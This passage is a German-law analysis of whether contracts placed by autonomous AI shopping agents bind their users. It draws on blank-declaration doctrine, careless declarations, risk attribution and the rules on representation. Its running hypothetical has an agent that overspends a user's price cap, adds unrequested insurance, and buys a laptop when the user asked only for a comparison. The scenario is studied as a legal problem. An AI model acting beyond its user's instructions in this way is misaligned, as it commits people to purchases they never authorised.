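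Austria's Supreme Court (OGH) treats the two kinds of blank differently. It applies the ordinary law of authority to an open blank, so the declaration counts as the signer's only if the other person was authorised to complete it. It treats a hidden blank as the signer's declaration but allows the signer to challenge the contract for mistake or deceit, under the strict conditions that Austrian law sets for mistakes generally. It confirmed this in 2015 in the case of an investor who had signed a blank order form, which his financial adviser filled in against their agreement and faxed to the bank. A legal system can therefore bind the signer to a misused blank and still allow them to avoid the contract.

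### Guarantees and the need for written terms

For some transactions, German law does not allow a person to sign first and leave the important terms for later. The main example is the guarantee, by which one person promises to answer for another's debt. Under § 766 BGB, the guarantor must make this promise in writing.

In BGH (1996), published as BGHZ 132, 119, a car-hire company wanted credit for its Dresden branch. The lender insisted on a personal guarantee from each of the three directors and supplied a form with no limit on time or amount. One director signed it while the spaces for the creditor and the principal debtor were empty, and the lender filled them in after getting the form back. The company went bankrupt in 1993, and the lender sued the director for 142,271.77 DM plus interest. The director won in the end because the court found the guarantee void.

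For decades, the courts accepted blank guarantees if the guarantor had orally authorised somebody to complete them. The BGH abandoned this rule, reasoning that the writing requirement exists to make guarantors think before they commit themselves. They should see the creditor, the debtor and the debt "in black and white" before signing. A signature on an incomplete form shows that the signer is willing to guarantee something, but the signer cannot tell from the form how large the risk is. A guarantor may still sign a blank form, but must give somebody written authority to complete it.

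The court was also worried about proof. Under § 440(2) of the Code of Civil Procedure, if a signature is genuine, the law presumes that the text above it is genuine too. Guarantors who had signed a blank therefore had to prove that someone had completed it wrongly, often with only their own account of a conversation as evidence.

This protection may disappear when the recipient cannot see that the document was signed blank. In Universität zu Köln's teaching case *Blankobürgschaft*, a guarantor signs a blank form and sets an oral limit of €10,000, but the bank claims €50,000. The guarantee is void for lack of form, but the guarantor is still liable under § 172(2) by analogy if the bank received a complete document and neither knew of the misuse nor was grossly negligent in missing it. The lender in the 1996 case could hardly have argued this, because it had filled in the gaps itself.

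The 1996 decision does not affect the laptop order, which needs no particular form. But if a user told an agent aloud to guarantee a friend's debt, the guarantee would be void under the reasoning of that decision, even if the agent could otherwise complete declarations for the user.

### From the signed form to the running agent

Köhler compared computers with people filling in forms that have already been signed. Later writers, among them Sester and Nitschke, Gitter and Roßnagel, and Grapentin, applied the comparison to software agents that make their own decisions. As Müller reconstructs their account, the user issues a blank declaration by switching the agent on. The agent fills it in when it sends an order, and the seller receives the user's own declaration.

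The blanket-declaration theory has a clear advantage over the theory of computer declarations, since someone who signs a blank document does not need to know what the other person will write. It also helps with the requirement that the user must have issued the order, because the user deliberately releases the incomplete declaration and leaves the rest to the agent. Konertz and Schönhof reject the blanket-declaration theory but concede that it would solve this problem.

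The comparison works only if a machine can complete a blank. Some think it cannot, because the authority to fill in a blank is a legal position that only a legal person can hold. Kleiner's *Die elektronische Person* (2021) examines this objection and ultimately proposes making such systems a new kind of legal person. Müller sets out two replies. First, if filling in the blank is only a factual act, whoever does it needs no legal capacity. Second, if the law attributes a document to the signer even when another responsible adult completed it, it should do so all the more when the signer used a mere technical system.

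The second reply is weaker than it sounds. A signer bound by a misused blank can at least claim compensation from the person who misused it, but Müller points out that an agent has no assets to claim against. Writing down a price may not require legal personality, but the existing rule is easier to justify when the signer has someone to sue.

### Awareness and warning

It is also doubtful whether users know they are issuing blanks. Konertz and Schönhof argue that a blank must itself meet the requirements for a declaration of intent, including declaration awareness. A person who signs a form plainly has this awareness, but Konertz and Schönhof think lawyers would have to invent it for someone who merely starts an autonomous system.

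However, this objection holds only for the laptop user who asked for a comparison. The other users had a general declaration awareness, like someone who signs a form.

Konertz and Schönhof also object that someone who signs and hands over a document with blanks can see the danger, while someone who starts an autonomous agent gets no such warning. They argue that starting an agent amounts to handing over an infinite number of blanks. Müller agrees, and thinks that someone who uses agents to handle a large volume of business more efficiently does not expect to be liable for countless blanks.

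The car buyer of 1963 had signed one application, so the dealer could misuse it only once, whereas an agent with access to a shopping account can place a second order as easily as the first. A user who asks for "a laptop" has set a limit of one, but the seller cannot see this limit because it is in the user's instruction to the agent.

The lack of a warning is less decisive, because German law does not generally make the effect of a blank depend on one. The 1996 decision required a warning because § 766 BGB specifically protects guarantors. The car buyer had to accept the completed loan application, and nobody asked how clearly the form had warned him. In the postcard case, a pre-printed company name replaced the signature, and it also gave little warning. The objection therefore does not show that a user cannot issue a blank by starting an agent. But it does make it harder to defend binding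 the user with no right of avoidance, since such a strict rule is easier to accept for people who could see what they were risking.

Users can also receive warnings in other ways. Someone who enters payment details and then confirms that an agent may spend up to €1,200 has probably had a clearer warning than a customer who signs a stack of forms at a car dealership. But someone who switches on a general assistant still connected to a shopping account has had hardly any warning.

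### Müller's verdict

Müller acknowledges that the theory gives a clear answer, protects the counterparty, and places the risk on the person who presumably profits from the transaction. He still rejects it, mainly because users would have to perform every contract their agents concluded against instructions, without being able to avoid it or recover the loss from the agent. He fears this would discourage people from using agents for legitimate purposes, such as reducing the cost of doing business.

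He also doubts that the idea of completing a form "against instructions" applies to agents without adjustment. When an employee writes €11,500 instead of €12,000, it is obvious who departed from the instructions. An agent's behaviour, however, may depend on its programmer, whoever trained it, and how the two influences interact. The manufacturer may also change that behaviour with an update that leaves the user no time to react. The user would be liable to the seller in all these cases, even though someone else may have caused the departure.

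Also, not every counterparty needs the protection that the lender received in 1963. The recipient of a paper form cannot tell how the signer and the person who filled it in divided the work. Müller contrasts this with a counterparty that clearly sees it is dealing with an AI agent, or that uses one itself, as firms do in high-frequency trading. Such a counterparty knows that no human has checked the order and can take precautions.

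Finally, he argues that the two situations are too different. The signer of a blank has a particular transaction in mind and leaves someone else to fill in a detail such as the quantity, whereas a trading agent carries out a great many transactions and may have developed part of its strategy itself. Linardatos makes a similar comparison and, in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*, places the blanket theory among the "unbalanced" explanations, behind attribution by risk.

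This argument is strong for trading agents but much weaker for the laptop order. The laptop buyer also has one transaction in mind, has named the type of product and the maximum price, and leaves the agent to fill in the model, the shop and the exact price. These gaps are larger than in the shop-fittings contract and include the seller's identity, but people also sign guarantees with the creditor's name left blank. The blanket theory may therefore suit a single, well-defined errand even if it does not suit an agent that runs a whole line of business.

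Müller's complaint about severity is also directed more at the analogy to § 172(2) than at the blanket theory. Under the 1922 approach or the Austrian one, users could be responsible for what their agents filled in and still rely on the rules on mistake.

### Are classical blanks what they seem?

Robers disputes the assumption, shared by both sides in this debate, that the law on paper blanks is settled. He argues that scholars took the signer's liability for a misused blank as given, often by appealing to a sense of justice, and then looked for a doctrine to support it. In the process, they created special rules that do not match the general law on representatives and messengers.

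Robers treats completing a blank as ordinary representation. The signer who hands over the form has not yet declared anything to the counterparty and has only authorised somebody else to act. The person who fills in the gaps adopts the pre-written parts and makes their own declaration in the signer's name. Robers makes an exception for people with no discretion, whom he regards as mere assistants. They enter a figure that the signer has fixed or a value that the signer has precisely identified, such as a market price. This exception would cover the program that raises its bid by €1 after each refusal, but not an agent looking for a suitable laptop.

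Someone who completes the form against instructions acts as a representative without authority, so the signer does not have to perform the contract. The counterparty can claim damages from the signer for misconduct before the contract was concluded, including misconduct by the person who completed the form. Robers also allows the counterparty to enforce the part that the authority covered, provided that the completed text contains that part as a smaller version of the same thing and the person who completed the form was willing to conclude the contract without the excess. Robers applies these rules to both open and hidden blanks.

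He therefore rejects the analogy to § 172(2). A written power of attorney is addressed to third parties and states what the representative may do, while a blank does neither. Possession of a signed form may suggest that the holder is allowed to complete it, but does not show the limits of that permission. He also finds the appeal to liability for appearances circular, because the modern form of that liability developed partly from the assumption that the signer of a misused blank must perform.

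Robers argues against settled case law and almost all other scholars, so a court would probably still follow the 1963 decision. His point about limits is still strong for open blanks, where the counterparty knows that somebody else chose the terms and has only that person's word for how far the authority extends. It is weaker for hidden blanks, as in the 1963 case, where the lender saw a complete application and had no reason to ask about limits.

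Robers's analysis undermines the theory as applied to AI agents. The theory's supporters turned to blanks because an agent makes the decision but cannot, under current law, make a declaration of intent. The blank seemed to solve this by reducing the agent's part to a factual act. But Robers maintains that the person who completes a blank makes a declaration of their own. If so, an agent could take that person's place only if it could make a declaration too, which current law does not allow. Robers shows only that the law on blanks does not solve this problem, and he offers no solution of his own for software agents.

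### The laptop order as a blank

If a court accepted the blanket theory and applied the 1963 rule, the user would clearly have to pay for the suitable €1,150 laptop, since the agent filled in the blank as the user wished. The user would also have to pay for the gaming laptop. It is arguable whether "for work" limits the agent's authority to fill in the blank or only explains the purchase, but the answer would not affect a seller in good faith.

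The order for the €1,900 laptop is like the misused loan application. The agent has exceeded a clear limit and the seller could not have known, so the user must pay the full price and has no right to avoid the contract. This is harsher than treating the order as a defective computer declaration, which would let the user rely on the rules on mistake. The user would also be bound by the insurance at €15 a month.

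The limits of the authority would protect the user only if the seller knew or should have known of them, for example because the agent had copied the price cap into the order's comment field. If the agent identified itself, the user could also invoke Canaris's restriction to usual transactions. That might keep a private customer from being bound by an order for forty laptops, but it would help little at €1,900, which is an ordinary price for a laptop. Under the Austrian rule for open blanks, by contrast, the user would not be bound at €1,900, because the seller would know that an agent had chosen the terms and the agent had no authority for that price.

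Robers's rules would give the user more protection if a human assistant had completed the order. The insurance is the easiest case, because the assistant had authority to buy the laptop but not the insurance. The seller could enforce the sale of the laptop alone, provided the assistant would have bought it without the insurance. If the price was €1,900, the seller could claim damages, or might be able to hold the user to a sale at €1,200 if it preferred that to no sale.

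The user who asked only for a comparison has the best defence under any of these rules. The car buyer of 1963 gave the dealer a signed loan application to complete, but this user gave the agent nothing to complete. The seller could cite the postcard case and argue that the user left an agent with access to an account that regularly sends orders. But the business in that case was responsible because it let important messages go out on its postcards, and this user had not let the agent order anything.

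## Attribution by risk and by appearance

The doctrines of computer declarations and blanks both start from something the user decided, such as a bidding rule or a signature on an unfinished form. Under other theories, a person can be bound without any decision behind the particular declaration if they were careless, if the declaration came from a risk they control, or if it looked like theirs. These theories matter most for the laptop user who asked for a comparison and got a purchase, because that user never decided to buy anything.

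### Careless declarations

The leading case on carelessness is the BGH's *Sparkassen-decision* (1984). A manufacturer of steel buildings wanted bank guarantees from one of its customers. On September 8, 1981, a savings bank wrote to the manufacturer that it had taken on a guarantee of 150,000 DM for this customer, and asked how much the customer currently owed. The manufacturer thanked the bank and put the debt at about 236,000 DM. The bank then denied having given any guarantee. It later explained that its branch had wrongly assumed one already existed. In December the customer failed to pay a bill of exchange, and the manufacturer claimed the 150,000 DM from the bank.

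The court assumed in the bank's favour that its staff meant only to report a fact and did not know they were making a binding offer. The bank still had to pay. The court, which had until then left the question open, decided that a person without declaration awareness can still be bound if they failed to take ordinary care. A bank that sends such a letter to its customer's creditor has to expect the creditor to read it as a guarantee.

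The judges saw little difference between a person who says "buy" while thinking of a sale and one who uses the usual words for a purchase without thinking of any transaction. They wanted to give both the same choice. Either may avoid the declaration and pay reliance damages, or stand by it and receive whatever the other side owes in return.

The savings bank lost this choice through delay. It learned of the misunderstanding on September 21, but its first reply denied the guarantee without mentioning any lack of intention, and it did not explain itself until October 6. *Zurechnung von Dritthandeln im rechtsgeschäftlichen Bereich* (Huber, 2022), a study of when people answer for the acts of others, lists among the criticisms of the doctrine that avoidance is barred in practice. The bank's experience suggests that this happens because people who do not know they have made a declaration will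 usually deny it rather than avoid it. A user who receives an unexpected laptop may well make the same mistake by writing "I never ordered this."

Some scholars apply the 1984 rule to AI agents, but Konertz and Schönhof think it will rarely fit. They argue that even a careful person cannot tell that switching on an autonomous system has legal significance. They make an exception for systems built specifically to place orders and run by people with special knowledge, which ordinary consumers usually lack. They wrote this in 2020, and the standard of ordinary care changes with what people know. A user who links a shopping account to an assistant and reads on the setup screen that it can place orders will struggle to argue that an order was unforeseeable.

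Müller raises a different objection. He finds it contradictory to treat users of trading agents, who want the agents to make declarations, like the people covered by the 1984 rule, who make them by accident. One could reply that if careless people must answer for their declarations, people who deliberately set up an agent to make declarations should do so all the more. That is a good reason to bind users, but it leaves open on what terms. The 1984 court justified its rule partly by the right of avoidance, which might let an agent's user keep the good deals and cancel the bad ones. Müller considers denying users this right on the ground that exercising it would contradict their own conduct, but concludes that denying it would remove the basis of the rule.

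Only the laptop user who wanted a comparison lacked declaration awareness, so only that case needs the rule on carelessness. The rule gives users a reason to find out what an agent can do and to turn off purchases they do not want. It gives them little reason to take more than ordinary care, because under the rule they owe nothing for an order that a careful person would not have foreseen.

### The risk principle

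A stricter theory does not require carelessness. In *Die elektronische Willenserklärung*, a book on electronic declarations of intent, Wiebe (2002) built on Canaris's principles to argue that such declarations should be attributed by risk. In this model, the will is only one possible ground of attribution, alongside fault, reliance and the allocation of risk. As Kleiner describes it, an AI agent's message would first create the appearance of a valid declaration. The law would then treat this apparent declaration as the user's because it came from the user's sphere of risk.

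The main argument is that the user has the most control over the system. Wiebe adds the economic argument that the loss should fall on the party who could have prevented it most cheaply. Riehm expects the rule to make users configure and supervise their agents properly, since they would have to answer for every unwanted declaration. Konertz and Schönhof point out that only the user can make it clear to others that an agent is acting.

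These arguments apply strongly to the €1,900 laptop. The user could have given the agent a prepaid card with €1,200 on it or required confirmation before each purchase. Either step would have taken a few minutes. The seller would have to question every customer to discover such limits.

Control is a weaker argument when nobody can foresee what the agent will do, which is also when users most need a theory of attribution. Müller notes that Wiebe does not rely on control in such cases and instead uses secondary arguments from economics and the law of organisations. However, users can control the conditions under which an agent makes its choices even if they cannot predict those choices. The laptop user cannot know which model the agent will pick, but can decide whether it has a payment card and how much it can spend. This answers the objection for price and quantity, but not for a provider's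 update that changes the agent's behaviour overnight.

Hacker sees a similar difficulty with knowledge that a system generates but nobody can interpret. Attributing all of it to users would treat them worse than people who rely on human decisions, so he would limit attribution according to the effort one can reasonably expect. This limit would considerably weaken the risk principle, because it brings back a question much like the one about ordinary care.

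Critics also say that spheres of risk belong to the law of liability, not to the law of contract. Teubner calls attribution by risk a solution without any doctrine. That is somewhat unfair, since the BGB already allocates some risks in contract formation regardless of fault. An unread letter can take effect on receipt, and a person who avoids a declaration must generally pay reliance damages even if the mistake was excusable. But neither rule goes as far as holding users to contracts they never wanted, because the first presupposes that someone has made a declaration and the second does not force anyone to perform.

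Supporters of objective attribution disagree about whether users may later avoid such contracts. Wiebe would not allow it, while Müller prefers to apply the same rules as for careless declarations. The answer largely determines how strong an incentive users have to take precautions. A spending limit is well worth setting up if the user would otherwise have to pay €1,900 for a laptop, but many users will not bother if they can return it and pay only for the seller's wasted packaging and postage.

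The case for the principle is stronger when something goes wrong in performing an existing contract. Gebauer and Huber (2024) summarise Christiane Wendehorst's view in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a volume of comparative studies, that legal systems with objective spheres of risk have an advantage at this stage. But she found that none of the systems she compared yet had a convincing answer for defects in the formation of the contract.

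### Declarations without a will

De la Durantaye removes the mental elements from the definition of a declaration, so a person's conduct is enough if it looks like a legally significant declaration to an objective recipient. She argues that this fits the BGB's rules on secret reservations and mistakes. She also expects commerce to run more smoothly if people pay attention to how their conduct appears to others. Riehm goes further and argues that the link between will and declaration is already a legal fiction, so the law could assess it differently.

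This view removes the obstacle that led Konertz and Schönhof to deny most autonomous orders any legal effect. They accept that if the law no longer required a will, it could assign an order to the user simply because the user's account details came with it. They think this would be fair because the user runs the system to place such orders.

An order from the user's account looks the same whether the user, an agent or a thief sent it. De la Durantaye's test refers to the conduct of the person making the declaration, so it can establish that the message is an order without establishing whose order it is. To attribute an agent's order to its user, the objective view must be combined with the risk principle or a similar rule. Linardatos, who favours attribution by risk, adds that the objective view does not explain well when and how the recipient comes to understand the declaration. If the seller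 also uses an agent, there may be no person who understands it.

More broadly, Müller worries that an exception would become the rule. If courts only had to separate spheres of risk, private autonomy (the idea that contracts take effect because the parties want them) would matter less, and he doubts that contracts could still serve both sides' interests. He notes that even de la Durantaye ultimately gives the parties' actual ideas priority over what they declared. He also fears for consumers, because a company with superior technical knowledge might find ways to challenge the contracts its own agents had made.

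The court gave a partial reply in its 1984 judgment. It said that the law of declarations rests on self-determination but also protects the recipient's trust, and that the power to avoid a declaration leaves enough room for self-determination. This reply is convincing only if users keep that power. A strict risk principle that takes it away is much harder to reconcile with private autonomy. Müller leaves the dispute over the objective view open and assumes for his own analysis that a declaration needs inner elements.

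Under an objective test, the message an agent sends would matter more than the user's instruction. A carefully worded prompt would not protect users from an order that departs from it, so they would have good reason to review the final basket before the agent submits it.

### When someone else uses the account

German courts have been much less willing to bind account holders when another person placed the order. In March 2008, someone used a woman's eBay account to offer the complete furnishings of a bar and bistro, with a starting price of €1. A bidder entered a maximum bid of €1,000. He was the highest bidder when the auction ended early the next day, and he later sued the woman for €32,820, the difference between his bid and what he thought the goods were worth.

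According to the findings of the lower court, her fiancé had placed the offer while she was staying with her mother. He had come across her login details by chance and used them without her knowledge. The BGH's *Vertragliche Haftung für unbefugte Nutzung eines eBay-Mitgliedskontos* (2011) upheld the dismissal of the claim. Bidders were entitled to think that the offer came from her, but this was not enough to bind her. The court applied the rules on representation by analogy, so she would have been bound only if she had authorised the offer, approved it afterwards, or created one of two kinds of apparent permission:

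- Tolerated authority (*Duldungsvollmacht*) exists if a person knowingly lets someone else act as their representative, and the counterparty may in good faith conclude that the representative has authority.
- Apparent authority (*Anscheinsvollmacht*) exists if the person does not know but could have discovered and prevented the conduct with due care, and the counterparty may assume that the person knows and approves.

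Apparent authority usually also requires repeated conduct over some time. According to *Ergänzungen zur Sitzung am 13.11.2019*, a Universität Heidelberg teaching note on the case, courts generally require this for tolerated authority as well. The woman had not tolerated any such conduct, and her fiancé was using the account for the first time.

The bidder argued that the account holder had failed to protect her password. The court replied that careless storage may make an account holder liable for infringements of copyright or trade marks, but does not create a contract. It added that, given the state of internet security, a bidder could not safely assume that the owner of a password-protected account was the person using it. In a later eBay dispute that reached the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht in Bremen, the lower court likewise found that suspicion of careless storage did not establish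 apparent authority.

eBay's terms stated that members were liable for all activities on their accounts, but this did not help the bidder either. The terms applied between eBay and each member. Even if they had been meant to protect other users, the court would have struck the clause down, because it would have made members liable without limit for misuse they could neither know about nor prevent.

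Huber finds the 2011 judgment unconvincing. The bidder thought he was dealing with the account holder herself, so there was no apparent representative whose authority he could have relied on. For the same reason, Huber considers it irrelevant how often someone has secretly used an account. His criticism of the court's reasoning is persuasive, but it does not show that the woman should have had to deliver the furniture.

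The judgment is a serious obstacle to the risk principle. The court said that the BGB places the risk that authority is missing on the counterparty, and that carelessness by the supposed principal is not enough to shift it. Under the 1984 rule, however, carelessness is enough to bind people who misjudge their own conduct. Much therefore depends on whether an agent's order is more like the bank's letter or the fiancé's offer.

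One recent case points towards treating a system's output as its operator's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations by its website's chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. But that case concerned misleading statements to consumers, and the court in the 2011 judgment warned against applying standards from other areas of liability to contract formation.

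§ 179 BGB provides a better reason to distinguish agents from the fiancé. Under that provision, someone who acts without authority may be personally liable to the counterparty. This makes it more acceptable not to bind the account holder, but an agent has nothing to pay with. The user has also normally chosen to give the agent access, whereas the woman had not shared her login details.

### A voice assistant that orders by mistake

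A voice assistant that mistakes a command about the lights for a purchase order falls between the two cases. Konertz and Schönhof find no declaration here, not even a careless one, although the owner spoke deliberately and the shop received what looks like an ordinary order.

This is convincing for the first mistaken order. If a parcel arrives and the owner leaves voice purchasing on, a second mistaken order is easier to foresee. A court applying the 1984 test could then find that the owner should have switched the function off or set a spoken code.

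Visitors can also speak to the device. If it is supposed to respond only to the owner's voice but a visitor manages to order something, Konertz and Schönhof would not hold the owner responsible for the appearance that the visitor had permission, because the owner had adequate security in place. If the device obeys anyone, they compare it to a telephone. The Federal Court of Justice has held that merely having a telephone line does not suggest that every caller has the subscriber's permission. Unlike a telephone, however, an assistant automatically sends account details that the owner has stored in it. Konertz and Schönhof consider this at least negligent and would make the owner liable for misconduct before a contract is concluded. That liability does not mean that the owner has to perform the visitor's order. If the visitor had only asked about the lights, there would be even less reason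 to find a declaration.

### A comparison that ends in a purchase

The risk principle would bind the four users who asked for a laptop, including those who got the wrong machine, the wrong price or unwanted insurance. It is less clear that the principle should bind the user who asked for a comparison. If this user must answer for the order just because it came from their system and account, the seller has a contract. But Konertz and Schönhof justify attribution by the purpose for which the user runs the system, and this user was not running it to buy anything. The case would be harder if the user had set up the assistant to shop and then, on one occasion, asked it for a comparison.

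Under the 1984 rule, the outcome depends on what the user could have foreseen. If the agent was supposed to have no access to payments but found a card number saved in the browser, a careful user would probably not have expected an order, so there would be no declaration. If the user had linked a shopping account, allowed purchases and ignored a warning that the agent might complete them without asking, a court could find the user careless. The user would then have a contract but could avoid it promptly and pay reliance damages. Neuner would reach a similar result by awarding reliance damages without finding any declaration.

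If a court instead followed the 2011 judgment, a first unrequested purchase would not bind the user, even if the user had been careless with the account, because the seller could not rely on the password alone and the user had tolerated nothing. This rule gives users little reason to restrict an agent's access before anything has gone wrong, but a strong reason to act afterwards, because someone who learns of the purchase and keeps the laptop may be approving it. If the agent then orders from the same shop repeatedly and the user knowingly pays each time, the shop can start to argue that the user has tolerated its purchases.

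## The agent as messenger or as representative

In the eBay case, the Federal Court of Justice used the rules on representation to decide whether a woman was bound by her fiancé's offer. These are the BGB's ordinary rules for concluding contracts on another person's behalf, and many German scholars would extend them to AI agents. The order for the laptop would then be the agent's declaration rather than the user's, and it would bind the user as long as the agent kept within its authority. The seller might therefore have no contract if the agent exceeded the user's price cap, even if the seller had never seen the cap.

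### Carrying a declaration and making one

A messenger (*Bote*) delivers someone else's declaration. *Stellvertretung und Drittbezug*, a teaching script from Universität des Saarlandes, calls the messenger a "letter on legs". A representative (*Stellvertreter*) makes their own declaration in another person's name. Under § 164(1) BGB, that declaration takes effect directly for and against the principal if it falls within the representative's authority.

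If a man asks his neighbour to tell a shop that he will take the silver laptop in the window for €1,150, she is his messenger. If he instead asks her to get him a decent laptop for up to €1,200, she is his representative, because she has to choose one.

A six-year-old can carry a message but cannot act as a representative. Universität Trier's *Prüfung der Stellvertretung* explains that a representative has to form and declare a will of their own, which rules out people without legal capacity. Whether someone is a messenger or a representative also affects whose mistakes and whose knowledge count.

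Courts decide whether a person is a messenger or a representative by how that person appears to the recipient. The principal's private instructions do not settle the question, because the recipient did not hear them and needs to know whether the person can negotiate. If a neighbour is told to order a silver laptop but compares several models in front of the seller and haggles over the price, she appears to be a representative, and courts will treat her as one.

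An AI agent with discretion fits neither role. Müller reports Kainer and Förster's argument that an agent does more than transmit a declaration if it settles the content when the contract is made. The messenger comparison works if the user has picked the exact laptop and leaves only the checkout form to the agent. If the user instead says "Buy me a laptop for work, at most €1,200", the agent has no declaration to deliver until it has chosen a laptop. But the agent is not an ordinary representative either, because the BGB assumes that representatives are persons.

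A shop that receives an order through the user's account sees one customer and no intermediary, so outward appearance does little to show whether the agent is a messenger or a representative. Under § 164(2), people who do not reveal that they are acting for somebody else are generally bound by the contract themselves. Applied literally, this would make the agent the buyer of the laptop. Müller avoids this result with the rule on people who act under another person's name, which applies § 164 by analogy. He also expects agents to identify themselves, because the draft of the EU's AI Act that he used required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. But it is doubtful that an agent filling in an automated checkout form is dealing with people in that sense.

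### The case for an analogy

German courts can extend a statutory rule by analogy if the statute has an unintended gap and the unregulated case involves comparable interests. Müller thinks both conditions are met. The drafters of the BGB knew of vending machines but could not have foreseen machines that choose the terms of a contract. Kaulbach objects that the drafters had already decided that only humans can form a legally relevant will. Müller replies that the drafters' published reasons require somebody to will the legal result but do not expressly require a human will.

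The interests are similar because people use both representatives and agents to do more business than they could manage alone. Müller adds that a user who starts an agent is choosing a way to do business, whereas the risk principle treats this as a hazard to be controlled.

The individual steps also correspond to those of representation. Specht and Herold treat starting the agent as the grant of authority, and the agent's order as the final, concrete form of the user's abstract instructions. This describes the laptop order better than the theories of computer declarations and blanks do. The user told the agent more or less what they would have told a human assistant, so there is no need to pretend that they chose the machine or signed an incomplete form.

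*A legal analysis of human and electronic agents* (2004) had already found that electronic and human agents behave in structurally similar ways. Most objections to the analogy concern the fact that software is still not a person.

### Partial legal capacity

One objection to treating an AI agent as a representative is that only a legal person can make a declaration of intent, and the law of agency does not apply without one (DiMatteo, Poncibò and Cannarsa, 2022, *AI as Agents*). Some German scholars add that the user could not grant authority to an AI agent, because only a legal person can hold it.

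Teubner (2018) suggests in *Digital Personhood* that the law could give agents only as much legal status as their role requires. An agent could then conclude contracts on the user's behalf but could not itself own a laptop or owe its price. Only autonomous software would qualify, which for Teubner means software that pursues its own goals and makes decisions nobody can predict. A program that raises its bid by €1 after each refusal would not qualify, but the laptop agent probably would. Where people and software work closely together, Teubner would instead make the human-machine association itself the contracting party, and for networks of many algorithms he would create risk pools that are liable for unlawful conduct.

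*Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer, 2019) likewise proposes a "halfway" status between object and person, called partial legal capacity. German law already has a somewhat similar idea. An unborn child, for example, can inherit, although legal capacity otherwise begins at birth.

Müller thinks that no new statute is necessary. He infers the agent's partial capacity from § 164 because recognizing it would serve an economic need and match what actually happens. This argument is somewhat circular, since the agent receives the capacity to represent because it would be useful as a representative. Müller also mentions a more modest version that avoids this problem, in which a court merely applies the consequences of § 164 to the agent's orders and leaves the agent's status open. This version is easier to defend because a representative acquires neither rights nor debts under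 the contract, so the agent would have little use for legal capacity.

### No will of its own

A representative must also be able to form a will. Under §§ 104 and 105 BGB, a child under seven cannot make a valid declaration, and neither can an adult whose lasting mental illness rules out a free decision. Critics of the analogy say software has no free will either.

Supporters of treating the AI agent as a representative rely on § 165 of the German Civil Code, under which a declaration is valid even if the representative has only limited legal capacity. A fifteen-year-old can therefore buy a laptop on a parent's behalf. The rule is sensible because the contract binds the parent, so the teenager needs no protection from it. Some scholars conclude that a representative needs no legal capacity at all, and that it is enough for an AI agent to be able to produce the declaration.

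Müller rejects this reading. According to the drafters' materials, the representative makes the decision and must therefore be capable of forming a will, although limited capacity is enough. He compares the agent to a minor. Parents can give a child money to spend independently (§ 110 BGB), and a user can similarly let an agent act within set limits. Agents can also imitate the abilities that matter in a transaction, such as gathering information, weighing it and reaching a decision. Müller, like Specht and Herold, therefore grants agents limited capacity by analogy, but only for representing their users.

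Kainer and Förster point out that the BGB uses age limits to show who lacks capacity, and that there is no equivalent for software. Müller accepts this and gives it as a reason for granting agents only limited capacity. But there is still no test that separates an agent with limited capacity from one with none. The lack of a test is probably more dangerous for users than for sellers, because the user bears the loss if an incompetent agent makes a poor choice within its authority.

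Teubner approaches the agent's missing will differently. In Verfassungsblog's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, he describes both companies and software agents as chains of communications to which society attributes actions. The comparison with companies shows that the law can recognise an actor without a mind. It helps less with the question of will, because a company has human directors who decide for it.

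### Authority and mandate

German law distinguishes a representative's authority (*Vollmacht*), which determines what they can do with effect for the principal, from their mandate, which consists of the principal's instructions and determines what they are allowed to do. For example, a company might authorise an employee to buy office equipment and privately tell her to avoid a certain shop. If she buys there anyway, the company has a contract with the shop, though it can discipline her.

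According to Universität Siegen's teaching notes, the principal generally bears the risk that a representative disobeys instructions. The counterparty normally has no duty to check those instructions. An instruction the counterparty cannot see may therefore fail to protect the user.

However, the principal can also limit the authority itself. Bezzenberger's *Vertretungsmacht* explains that a principal can grant authority by a declaration to the representative (internal authority) or to the third party (external authority). Someone who exceeds an internal authority acts without authority under § 177(1), according to Jura Online's *Gesetzliche Rechtsscheinshaftung des Vertretenen*. If the company had authorised its employee to spend only €1,200, it would not have to pay for a €1,900 laptop, even though the shop could not see this limit either. The main exceptions are tolerated and apparent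 authority.

The words "at most €1,200" can thus have opposite effects. If they limit the agent's authority, the seller has no contract at €1,900. If they only tell the agent how to use a wider authority, the user must pay. Many users first connect an agent to a shopping account and type their instructions later. A court could treat the connection as a broad authority and the later instruction as part of the mandate, or it could read the two together and find an authority that ends at €1,200. The broad reading is more likely if the user has registered the agent with the shop. That would be an external authority, which generally remains effective towards the shop until the user tells the shop otherwise (§ 170 BGB).

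Müller says that the scope of the authority follows from the parameters in the agent's programming. Precise parameters, he argues, take effort to set and reduce the benefit of an autonomous agent, while vague ones come close to a general authority and expose the user to more risk. If an agent modifies its own rules through learning, its user can hardly know in advance how far the authority extends. Müller therefore leans towards an authority for all transactions of a certain kind (*Gattungsvollmacht*) within the agent's field of use.

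This suits a trading system whose user has never settled the details. It suits the laptop order less well, because the user named a figure, which stays clear however much the agent learns. Müller also says that an agent can generally exceed its authority only if something disrupts its proper functioning. But an agent may work as designed and still buy the €1,900 laptop, for instance because it gives more weight to suitability for work than to price.

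According to Müller, Schirmer questions whether users can limit an agent's authority at the counterparty's expense. He compares the situation to company law, where outsiders cannot see the internal arrangements either. Riehm objects that without such limits every order would bind the user, much as under the theory of blanks, and the rules on representation would add nothing. This objection is persuasive because a separate concept of authority has little purpose if the authority has no limits.

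### When the agent exceeds its authority

A contract that a representative concludes without authority is provisionally ineffective under § 177. According to Universität des Saarlandes' *Vertretung*, the contract takes effect retroactively if the principal ratifies it, and the principal is not bound if they refuse. If the counterparty asks for a decision, the principal has two weeks to ratify, and silence counts as refusal.

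Under these rules, the laptop user could ratify the contract at €1,900 if it turned out to be a bargain and refuse if it did not. With a human representative, § 179 offsets this by letting the counterparty demand either performance or damages from the representative. Representatives who did not know that they lacked authority owe only reliance damages.

This safeguard fails when the agent has no assets, which many critics consider the main weakness of the analogy. The 2004 analysis proposed filling this gap with limited-liability "electronic persons", a register of agents, and liability funds. Müller doubts that users would gain much from this, since they would have to pay for the fund or the insurance themselves.

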